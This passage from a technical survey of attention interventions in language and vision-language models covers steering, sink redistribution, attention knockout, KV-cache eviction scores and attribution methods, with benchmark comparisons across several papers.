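Even random directions made the model favour the new fact, probably because they also enlarge the marked keys. Applying the random edit to all heads still helped on CounterFact but ruined performance on the pronoun task, in which the model has to rewrite a whole biography. In Gemma3-12B, random directions cut the pronoun score from 95.0 to 51.2 even when applied only to the chosen heads.

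The effect of steering also depends on which tokens receive the extra attention. Li and colleagues gave models 30 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. Models often miss an answer in the middle of such a prompt. Steering towards the middle passages greatly improved accuracy for answers there, but steering towards all 30 could slightly worsen the problem. PASTA usually performed worse than the unsteered model with either set of passages. In long reasoning tasks, the right target also changes as the model writes. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that steering worked better when it updated the marked tokens and the strength during generation than when both stayed fixed.

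### Moving attention to the image

A vision-language model turns an image into tokens and reads them together with the text. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that some image tokens, mostly in the background, act as attention sinks. Blocking the text from attending to these sinks barely changed performance in LLaVA-1.5-7B, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it significantly. The sinks received more attention but contributed shorter vectors.

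This may seem to conflict with the vision-transformer experiments described earlier, in which removing attention to a sink was disruptive. The results could differ because the language model inside LLaVA has another sink at its first token, which can take up much of the weight that the image sinks lose.

Kang and colleagues then moved 60% of the attention weight from the sinks, in both text and image, to the other image tokens, in proportion to the weights those tokens already had. They did this only in heads that attended to the image and placed enough of that attention on tokens other than sinks. The table compares versions of this method on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in an image, and MM-Vet, a broader test of questions about images.

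| Tokens that receive the weight | Heads | POPE accuracy | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | 84.8 | 31.1 |
| Image | Chosen | 85.9 | 33.7 |
| Image and text | Chosen | 85.3 | 33.5 |
| Text | Chosen | 70.0 | 26.7 |
| Image | All | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The three versions with chosen heads move the same fraction of the sinks' weight. Moving it to image tokens improves performance slightly, while moving it to text tokens lowers the POPE score by 15 points. So the amount moved cannot by itself predict the output change. A POPE score of 0.0 means the model stopped answering, since guessing "yes" or "no" would score about 50.

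Five other models also showed gains, but these were often small. Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, rose from 82.5 to 82.8 on a standard set of visual questions. This may be partly because spreading the weight over all image tokens also favours irrelevant ones. Wang, Li and Liu (2026) criticise earlier methods for this in *Attention to details, logits to truth*, and instead favour image tokens that resemble the text.

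In other circumstances, moving attention to text can work better. In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B's tendency to answer "yes" whatever the question. In such models, the tokens before the image, which include the first token and a system message, often receive over 70% of the attention. The researchers moved all of this attention to the image and the question in the last eight of the model's 32 layers. This lowered the rate of "yes" answers on all six tests and improved accuracy on five. Moving the attention only to the question generally worked better than moving it only to the image.

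The exception was MME, whose questions are often about the general content of an image, such as what landmark it shows. On MME, the redistribution made the model answer "yes" less often but did not make it more accurate.

Their control shows what part of the intervention mattered. When they set the same weights to zero without rescaling the others, performance hardly improved. On one test with objects edited out of photographs, accuracy was 84.4% after removal alone and 88.4% after redistribution. The formula for the head output and the earlier deletion formula explain how this can happen. Let P be the weight on the system tokens, s their average value vector, and o the original head output:

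change from removal alone = −P · s

change from redistribution = P / (1 − P) · (o − s)

If the system tokens' contribution, s, is close to zero, as it often is for attention sinks, removing it without redistributing the attention changes the head output very little. If those tokens receive 70% of the attention (P = 0.7), redistributing it to the other tokens makes the head output about 3.3 times as long. The result would then come from amplifying the other tokens, and the system tokens' content would hardly matter.

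Researchers disagree about whether a lack of attention to the image makes a model describe objects that aren't there. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) found comparable attention to the image for real and invented objects and concluded that insufficient attention is not the cause. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) reported that attention to the image does predict these errors, based on about 3,000 object mentions by LLaVA-1.5-7B. But the second study averaged attention scores before softmax. Adding the same amount to every score raises this average without changing the attention weights, so both findings can be true.

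### Blocking single links

Attention knockout is a more precise intervention. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used it to trace how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They set the attention score from the last position to each position in "Beats Music" to minus infinity, in every head over a window of layers. This stopped the last position from reading from the subject in those layers, though other positions still could. The window was nine of 48 layers in a GPT-2 model and five of 28 in GPT-J.

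For about 1,200 facts that each model had completed correctly, blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, such as "is owned by", cut it by 35% to 45%, and these words mattered in earlier layers than the subject. Attention to the same tokens can therefore matter much more in some layers than in others.

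Geva and colleagues also passed the vector at the subject's last token through the output layer. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were words associated with the subject, such as "Marvel" and "armor" for Iron Man. Feed-forward layers had added most of this information earlier. This suggests that the attention links become critical once the subject's vector contains the information needed for the answer.

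A knockout redistributes attention as deleting the blocked tokens from a cache would, except that it can apply to a single query position and a few layers. The drop in probability therefore combines the effect of losing the blocked information with the effect of the extra weight on the remaining tokens. *WISH* (2026) uses the exact weight changes to estimate how blocking image tokens affects the logit of a target word.

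Researchers now use knockouts on many kinds of model, and their choice of layers can determine the result. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) blocked attention to trigger tokens that make a model switch language, and found that layers 0 and 17 were critical. Blocking attention to the trigger no longer removes its information once attention has copied that information to other positions. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) also warns that the effect depends on which part of the prompt and which layers are chosen.

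That study reports the change in average log-probability as a percentage of its original size, which, as the paper notes, exaggerates effects in more confident models. If a knockout lowers the log-probability by 0.1, the effect is 100% for a model that started at −0.1 and 10% for one that started at −1.

Because blocking any link disturbs the computation, a knockout needs a control. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares blocking the links under study with blocking other kinds of links in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) identifies heads that seem to associate a cultural identity with an item, then blocks the link to the relevant identity and, as a control, the link to an unrelated one. It also repeats the knockout 100 times to estimate how large an effect could arise by chance.

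The choice of examples also matters. *Direct or Mediated?* (2026), which traces how models use audio, performs knockouts mainly on questions that the intact model answers reliably. This makes a loss easier to detect, but it leaves out cases where the model was unsure and a small intervention might have changed the answer. *Back to the Question* (2026) instead starts with errors caused by distracting images, blocks attention to those images in the middle layers, and counts how many answers this corrects.

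Architecture may also affect which links are critical. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a 2025 cross-architecture study, the early attention layers of Qwen models contributed more than the feed-forward layers to recalling a fact at the subject's last token, unlike in the GPT models. However, the study blocked a layer's whole output, so its results don't isolate the effect of redistributing attention.

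### States the model does not normally reach

An intervention can put a model into an internal state that no ordinary input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of methods for editing internal vectors produce such states. It also shows that they can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use. An edit may then produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason.

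As long as edited attention weights are non-negative and sum to one, the head output is still an average of the existing value vectors. InstABoost suggests this constraint as a reason why attention steering harmed fluency less than adding new vectors to the residual stream did.

The average can still be far from anything the head normally produces. In the earlier example of a sink with 90% of the weight, moving that weight to the other tokens makes the output vector ten times as long. Doing this in many heads and layers at once gives later layers an unfamiliar combination of inputs, which could explain why Kang and colleagues' model stopped answering when they redistributed attention in every head. Such a failure shows that the edit disrupts the model, but it is poor evidence about the effect of an attention shift that a new prompt might cause.

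But an unusual state does not always make an experiment misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tries to distinguish the cases where it does from those where it doesn't by testing interventions where the true mechanism is known. It also cites a finding that estimates from replacing internal vectors include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and the replacement. This is a reason to prefer small, graded changes. A single knockout of a heavily weighted link also cannot show whether the output responds smoothly or jumps.

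Similarly, a null result doesn't show that the attention changes caused by a new prompt would also leave the output unchanged. A mild attention bias may keep every vector within the stable regions described earlier, while a new prompt moves attention much further. Self-repair can also hide the loss of one head's information if later heads supply it.

### Why a small shift can matter more than a large one

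The interventions move very different amounts of attention. The table applies the odds rule to one head, for a group of tokens that starts with 5% or 0.5% of the attention weight.

| Intervention | Factor on the odds | 5% becomes | 0.5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-word bias of 2 | 7.4 | 28% | 3.6% |
| InstABoost, strongest setting | 20 | 51% | 9.1% |
| PASTA | 100 | 84% | 33% |
| Knockout | 0 | 0% | 0% |

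PASTA's near-total success on CounterFact is less surprising given how much of a head's attention it can shift. The size of the shift doesn't explain the knockout results, though. Blocking tokens that hold 5% of a head's attention weight shifts only that 5%, the smallest shift in that column, yet blocking a subject removed more than half of an answer's probability at the most sensitive layers. Small shifts could add up, because the knockout covered every head in several layers, and the subject may have held more than 5% of the weight in some heads.

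The more important difference is probably in what the tokens' value vectors contain. By the upper layers, the subject's last token carries facts that the last position needs and may not be able to get elsewhere. A comma or an article may offer little that nearby tokens do not, so extra attention to it would move weight between similar contributions. Dangal and Shakya did not measure the value vectors, so this is a guess about their experiment. *Focus Matters* (2026) gives more direct evidence from the image-processing part of vision-language models. Changing the value vectors of tokens that received little attention, in the layers where attention is most selective, had a particularly strong effect on how often the models invented objects.

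The choice of heads matters because a head that fetches facts or copies text can use extra attention to a marked span, while a head that tracks position or attends mostly to a sink token loses its normal function. Editing all heads combines these effects. Whether this helps overall seems to depend on the strength of the edit, since InstABoost's modest factor worked when applied to every head and PASTA's factor of 100 did not.

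Few of these experiments report how much attention weight they moved on each text, so most cannot show how much the output changes per unit of weight moved. Those with detailed results also used models with at most 14 billion parameters, because editing attention requires access to a model's internals.

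## How well attention scores rank actual output changes

Choosing which tokens to evict from a KV cache requires ranking them by how much evicting each would change the output. A score can rank them well without bounding the size of the change, so eviction tests the statistical claim that attention predicts output change.

Deleting tokens is a good test of attention scores because both the attention weight and the output change can be measured. The weight on the deleted tokens is known in advance, and within one head it equals the amount redistributed to the remaining tokens. Rerunning the model without those tokens gives the true change in its output probabilities.

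Hwang and colleagues made this comparison in 2026. They measured the true change in output as the KL divergence from the next-token probabilities with the full cache to those with the reduced cache. For a whole continuation, the KL divergence is the next-token divergence plus the expected divergence over all later tokens. A program can estimate the next-token part when it deletes tokens from the cache, but the rest depends on text the model has not yet written.

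### From deleted tokens to a KL estimate

Running the model once for every possible set of deletions would take far too long. Hwang and colleagues instead estimate the result from a single run with the full cache:

1. For each head, use the deletion formula to calculate how its output would change if its queries, keys and values stayed the same. Then multiply the change by the head's output matrix.
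2. Add up these changes over all heads and layers. The sum is the estimated change in the final residual vector.
3. Multiply the sum by the Jacobian of the final normalisation and then by the output matrix, which gives an estimated change δᵢ in the logit of each token i.
4. Add these changes to the original logits, apply softmax, and compute the KL divergence from the original probabilities.
5. Average the result over the last four positions of the prompt.

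The second step uses only the direct path. If pᵢ is the original probability of token i, the divergence in the fourth step simplifies to

KL = log Σ pᵢ exp(δᵢ) − Σ pᵢ δᵢ

For small changes, this is about half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability.

The same logit change therefore produces a larger divergence when probability is spread more evenly across tokens. Suppose there are two possible tokens and a deletion raises the logit of the first by 0.4. If each token had a probability of 0.5 before the deletion, the divergence is 0.020. If the first already had a probability of 0.99, the divergence is 0.0007, almost 30 times smaller.

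### Four scores for the same deletions

Hwang and colleagues checked the estimate on texts from LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks such as answering questions and writing summaries. They ran LLaMA3.1-8B with many sets of cache entries deleted, one set at a time, and compared the true KL divergence with four scores.

| Score for a set of deletions | Rank correlation with true KL |
|---|---|
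| Attention removed, as scored by SnapKV | 0.45 |
| Change in head outputs, as scored by CAOTE | 0.53 |
| Logit estimate, one deletion at a time | 0.67 |
| Logit estimate, all deletions together | 0.77 |

Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that a linear fit to the other explains. That share is 20% for removed attention and 59% for the joint logit estimate. Removed attention tends to rise with output change, but most of the variation in the ranking of output changes depends on something else. The 0.45 correlation is also for SnapKV's particular score, which adds up attention over a window at the end of the prompt and smooths it across neighbouring tokens.

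CAOTE's score uses the value vectors, but it averages the lengths of the changes across heads and layers. Changes that would cancel in the residual stream therefore count in full, as do changes that barely affect the logits.

The one-at-a-time logit estimate computes the divergence for each deletion separately and adds the results. Unlike CAOTE's score, it does not account for how deletions within a head combine, but it ranks the sets better. This suggests that a change's effect on the logits matters more here than interactions between deletions, although the two scores also differ in other ways. Interactions also matter, since estimating the deletions together accounts for the rise from 0.67 to 0.77.

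A direct-path estimate can rank output changes well even when later layers cancel much of each change. If they cancelled 70% of every change, the ranking would stay the same. Only uneven cancellation lowers the rank correlation, and it may explain part of the gap between 0.77 and 1.

In a separate test on LongBench and two sets of mathematics problems, Hwang and colleagues compared the scores with the KL divergence at later positions in a continuation. The logit estimate again had the clearest relationship with output change. They do not guarantee that this holds for every continuation, because later queries may amplify or reduce the effect of a deletion.

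### What a weaker ranking costs

Hwang and colleagues also used RULER to measure how well models performed after eviction. RULER is a set of synthetic tests in which a model must find or combine items in a long text. The table gives LLaMA3.1-8B's scores out of 100 on texts of 16,000 tokens. The model scores 75.0 with the full cache.

| Share of cache removed | SnapKV (attention) | CAOTE (head output) | Joint logit estimate |
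|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.0 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| 50% | 64.1 | 68.0 | 70.5 |
| 75% | 45.8 | 56.1 | 66.3 |
| 90% | 28.8 | 40.6 | 52.5 |

When only 10% of the cache is removed, enough unimportant tokens can be identified with any of the scores. When 90% was removed, selecting tokens by attention lost more than 60% of the original benchmark score, while selecting them by the joint estimate lost 30%. The methods ranked in the same order on Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. The differences were smaller on LongBench: with 90% removed, LLaMA3.1-8B scored 29.5 with SnapKV, 37.8 with CAOTE and 41.8 with the joint estimate, compared with 47.3 for the full cache.

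Better ranking may not explain all of the gap. SnapKV keeps the same number of tokens in every layer, while the joint method can keep more in the layers where deletions do more harm. Comparing the joint and one-at-a-time estimates within Hwang and colleagues' method avoids this problem. On RULER texts of 8,000 tokens with 75% removed, LLaMA3.1-8B scored 73.8 with the joint estimate and 71.9 with the one-at-a-time estimate. CAOTE scored 63.1 and SnapKV 56.8 in the same setting. Without the normalisation's Jacobian, the joint method's score fell to 71.8.

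The joint method searches only some of the possible combinations. It first collects twice as many candidates as it needs, choosing those with the smallest separate effects. It then adds them to the deleted set in batches, and after each batch it recalculates how much harm deleting each remaining candidate would do. Considering every token in the cache at each step raised the score only from 73.8 to 74.1 and took more than three times as long.

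The better ranking also takes more computation. In the 8,000-token test, choosing what to delete took 1.68 seconds per text, compared with 0.24 for SnapKV. The total time was 8.11 seconds, still less than the 8.91 seconds with the full cache.

A method can also do well without estimating logits. R-KV, designed for models that write long chains of reasoning, combines a token's importance with a measure of how redundant it is. Hwang and colleagues tested it on MATH500, a set of math problems, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that could write up to 8,192 tokens. They reduced the cache of generated tokens to about a twelfth of its size.

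| Method | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| Full cache | 84.2 |
| Joint logit estimate | 80.4 |
| R-KV | 79.2 |
| CAOTE | 65.2 |
| SnapKV | 58.8 |

On AIME competition problems, R-KV scored 21.1 and the joint estimate 20.0, a difference of one correct answer in 90 attempts. Information about redundancy may therefore make up for much of what attention weights leave out.

### DropKV and CriticalKV

DropKV corrects the attention weights using each value vector's distance from the head output, while CriticalKV uses the vector's length. Neither method calculates the resulting change in the logits. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DropKV, compared the two on RULER texts of 128,000 tokens, keeping 5% of the cache.

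| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-1M | Mistral-7B-512K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 84.8 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| SnapKV | 79.6 | 76.7 | 77.7 |
| CriticalKV | 78.7 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| DropKV | 82.0 | 83.8 | 85.4 |

Nearly all of DropKV's advantage over SnapKV comes from two of the 11 tasks, which both ask the model to find an item hidden in the text. On one of them, Qwen scored 16.4 with SnapKV and 81.6 with DropKV. On the other nine tasks, the two methods were within three points of each other in all three models. This fits Zhang and colleagues' exhaustive search, in which attention weight did noticeably worse only where the two scores disagreed strongly. On LongBench, DropKV led SnapKV by only 1.1 to 1.6 points.

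Feng and colleagues reported much better results for CriticalKV. They added their correction to three existing eviction methods and tested them on RULER texts of 32,000 tokens, keeping 40% of the cache. One of the three, AdaKV, also selects tokens by attention but gives some heads more of the cache than others.

| Model | Full cache | SnapKV | SnapKV, corrected | AdaKV | AdaKV, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
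| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.1 | 67.9 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 86.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.3 | 32.2 | 41.6 | 34.9 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.9 | 63.9 | 81.1 | 71.1 | 83.9 |

On LongBench, the correction improved 88 of 90 comparisons outside computer code, where eviction does little harm and sometimes helps.

The timing of the eviction may explain why CriticalKV gained so much here and so little in DropKV's tests. Feng and colleagues deleted tokens before the model received the question. Attention at that stage can't reflect what the question requires, so the length of the value vectors may add more information. Zhang and colleagues scored tokens using attention from the last eight tokens of the prompt, where the question usually is.

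These differences also make it hard to compare scores between papers. SnapKV on Llama-3.1-8B kept 94% of the full RULER score in DropKV's tests with 5% of the cache, 75% in CriticalKV's tests with 40%, and 38% in Hwang and colleagues' 16,000-token tests with 10%. Text length is part of the reason, since 5% of 128,000 tokens is about 6,400 and 10% of 16,000 is 1,600. The tests also used different sets of tasks.

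Even attention measured at the end of the prompt may not reflect attention during the answer. Go and Park ranked heads by how strongly each attended to a single token in the prompt, leaving out sinks and the most recent tokens. The ranking at the last prompt token correlated at 0.58 with the ranking over the whole answer, compared with 0.77 for the ranking at the first generated token.

For programming tasks, the correlation at the first generated token was only 0.41, because answers begin with about five formatting tokens, such as the word that starts a function definition. At the first token with real content, the correlation was again 0.77. These figures compare attention with later attention, not with output change. But they show that a score can fail because it uses attention from the wrong moment, even if attention at the right moment would have been useful.

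### Forecasting the effect of removing text

Attribution methods are similarly designed to rank words or passages by how much they influenced an output, without removing each one and rerunning the model.

Combining attention weights across layers by a fixed rule can fail badly. Attention rollout multiplies the tables of attention weights from successive layers to estimate how much each input token contributes to the final vectors. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares rollout with leave-one-out in BERT models that classify film reviews. It also tests CP-LRP, which starts from the output score and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer. At each attention layer, CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes the score back only through the value vectors.

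| Method | Correlation, short reviews | Correlation, long reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP (credits weights and values) | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP (credits values only) | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Rollout is almost unrelated to the true effects, probably in part because it doesn't use the value vectors. CP-LRP does better, even though it doesn't account for the attention redistribution that removing a token always causes. On short reviews, it also does much better than AttnLRP, which assigns part of the credit to the attention weights. You et al. attribute much of AttnLRP's error to its linear approximation of softmax, which can be far off for a change as large as removing a token.

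Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, kept the attention weights but learned how much each head's weights should count. Their method, AT2, gives a passage s the score

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ · Aₕ(s)

Here Aₕ(s) is the total attention that head h gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Each head has a single coefficient θₕ, which is the same for every text.

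To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples and removed a random half of the input tokens, 32 times for each example. Each time, they recorded how likely the model was to produce its original answer. They then adjusted the coefficients until the scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with that likelihood. This took 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new text takes less than half the time of one run.

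One test of AT2 removed the five highest-scoring passages or tokens and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The other removed random sets of them and computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities, much like the comparison of eviction scores. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the tasks included summarising news and answering questions about documents.

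AT2 consistently did better than gradients and a plain average over heads. It performed about as well as methods that remove parts of each new text dozens of times and fit a separate model to the results, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where the plain average performed poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

HotpotQA questions require information from two passages mixed in with irrelevant ones. Keeping only the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the models' answers more than selecting passages by average attention did.

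### Why learned head weights help

Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed text by blocking attention to it in every head and layer. A head's attention weight on a passage is therefore close to the amount of attention that head redistributes when only that passage is removed. The plain average of these weights measures total redistribution, while AT2 scales each head's redistribution by a separate factor.

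The rates differ because heads differ in how far the deleted values lie from the head output, in their output matrices, and in how later layers respond. Taking a plain average assumes these factors are the same for every head, while a learned coefficient estimates their typical combined effect.

Suppose a model has three heads and only head A affects the answer, at a rate of 5 logits per unit of attention weight.

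| | Head A | Head B | Head C | Plain average | Drop in the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 3.0 |
| Passage 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The plain average ranks passage 2 first, although removing passage 1 changes the output six times as much as removing passage 2. Coefficients of 5, 0 and 0 correctly give both the order and the size of the effects.

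Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a case in which Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about the length of a football player's field goals. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend mostly to unrelated words. Averaging attention over all heads gives the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

A fixed coefficient for each head is compatible with Go and Park's finding that different heads become active at different times. AT2 measures attention while the model is writing the answer that AT2 has to explain, so a head that puts little attention on the text at that point contributes little, whatever its coefficient. The coefficient only has to describe how much the head's attention matters when the head is active.

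AT2 still can't distinguish two tokens that receive the same attention from the same heads but have different value vectors. It also adds up the effects of removing separate passages, although when two passages state the same fact, either one can make up for the loss of the other. The joint logit estimate can account for some of these interactions because it recalculates the head outputs for the whole set of deletions.

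*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar approach to models that reason about images. It averages each head's attention from a stretch of reasoning to each image region, then uses these averages to predict the effect of blocking that region. The attention data comes only from cases the model answered correctly, so the predictor may be less reliable for the mistakes that people most want explained.

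### Results that change with the test

Test results for the same attention scores can depend on how the experimenter removes text. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four classification tasks. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and measured how much of the model's original prediction remained, then did the same with 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, so 50% is no better than chance.

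The table gives win rates when the other tokens were deleted, with attention first and gradients second.

| Model | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Does one sentence follow from another? | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
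| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |

Attention usually did better than gradients, the reverse of Jain and Wallace's result for recurrent classifiers. In the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, attention did worse than chance in four and gradients in 14. But attention's median win rate was only 62%, so its choice typically beat 31 of 50 random ones. Basu and Chakraborty averaged attention over all heads and layers, the approach that did poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. Using learned coefficients instead might give higher win rates.

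Basu and Chakraborty also tried replacing the other tokens with tokens from different examples instead of deleting them. This keeps the text at its original length but may introduce misleading words. For Llama-3.2-3B on sentence pairs, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the rate for gradients barely changed. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate for attention rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. Deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves badly broken text, which may be why attention did better with replacement. Switching methods moved attention's win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of 28 cases.

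Attention's win rate also depended on the wording of the prompt. For GPT-2 on short film reviews, it was 72.7% with a standard prompt and 43.4% with a minimal one.

Agreement with human judgement does not show which result to believe. For three models on the sentence-pair task, Basu and Chakraborty compared the win rate with how closely the chosen tokens matched the words people marked as important. The absolute correlation was below 0.04 for every model, so a heatmap that highlighted sensible words was no more likely to identify the tokens that preserved the prediction.
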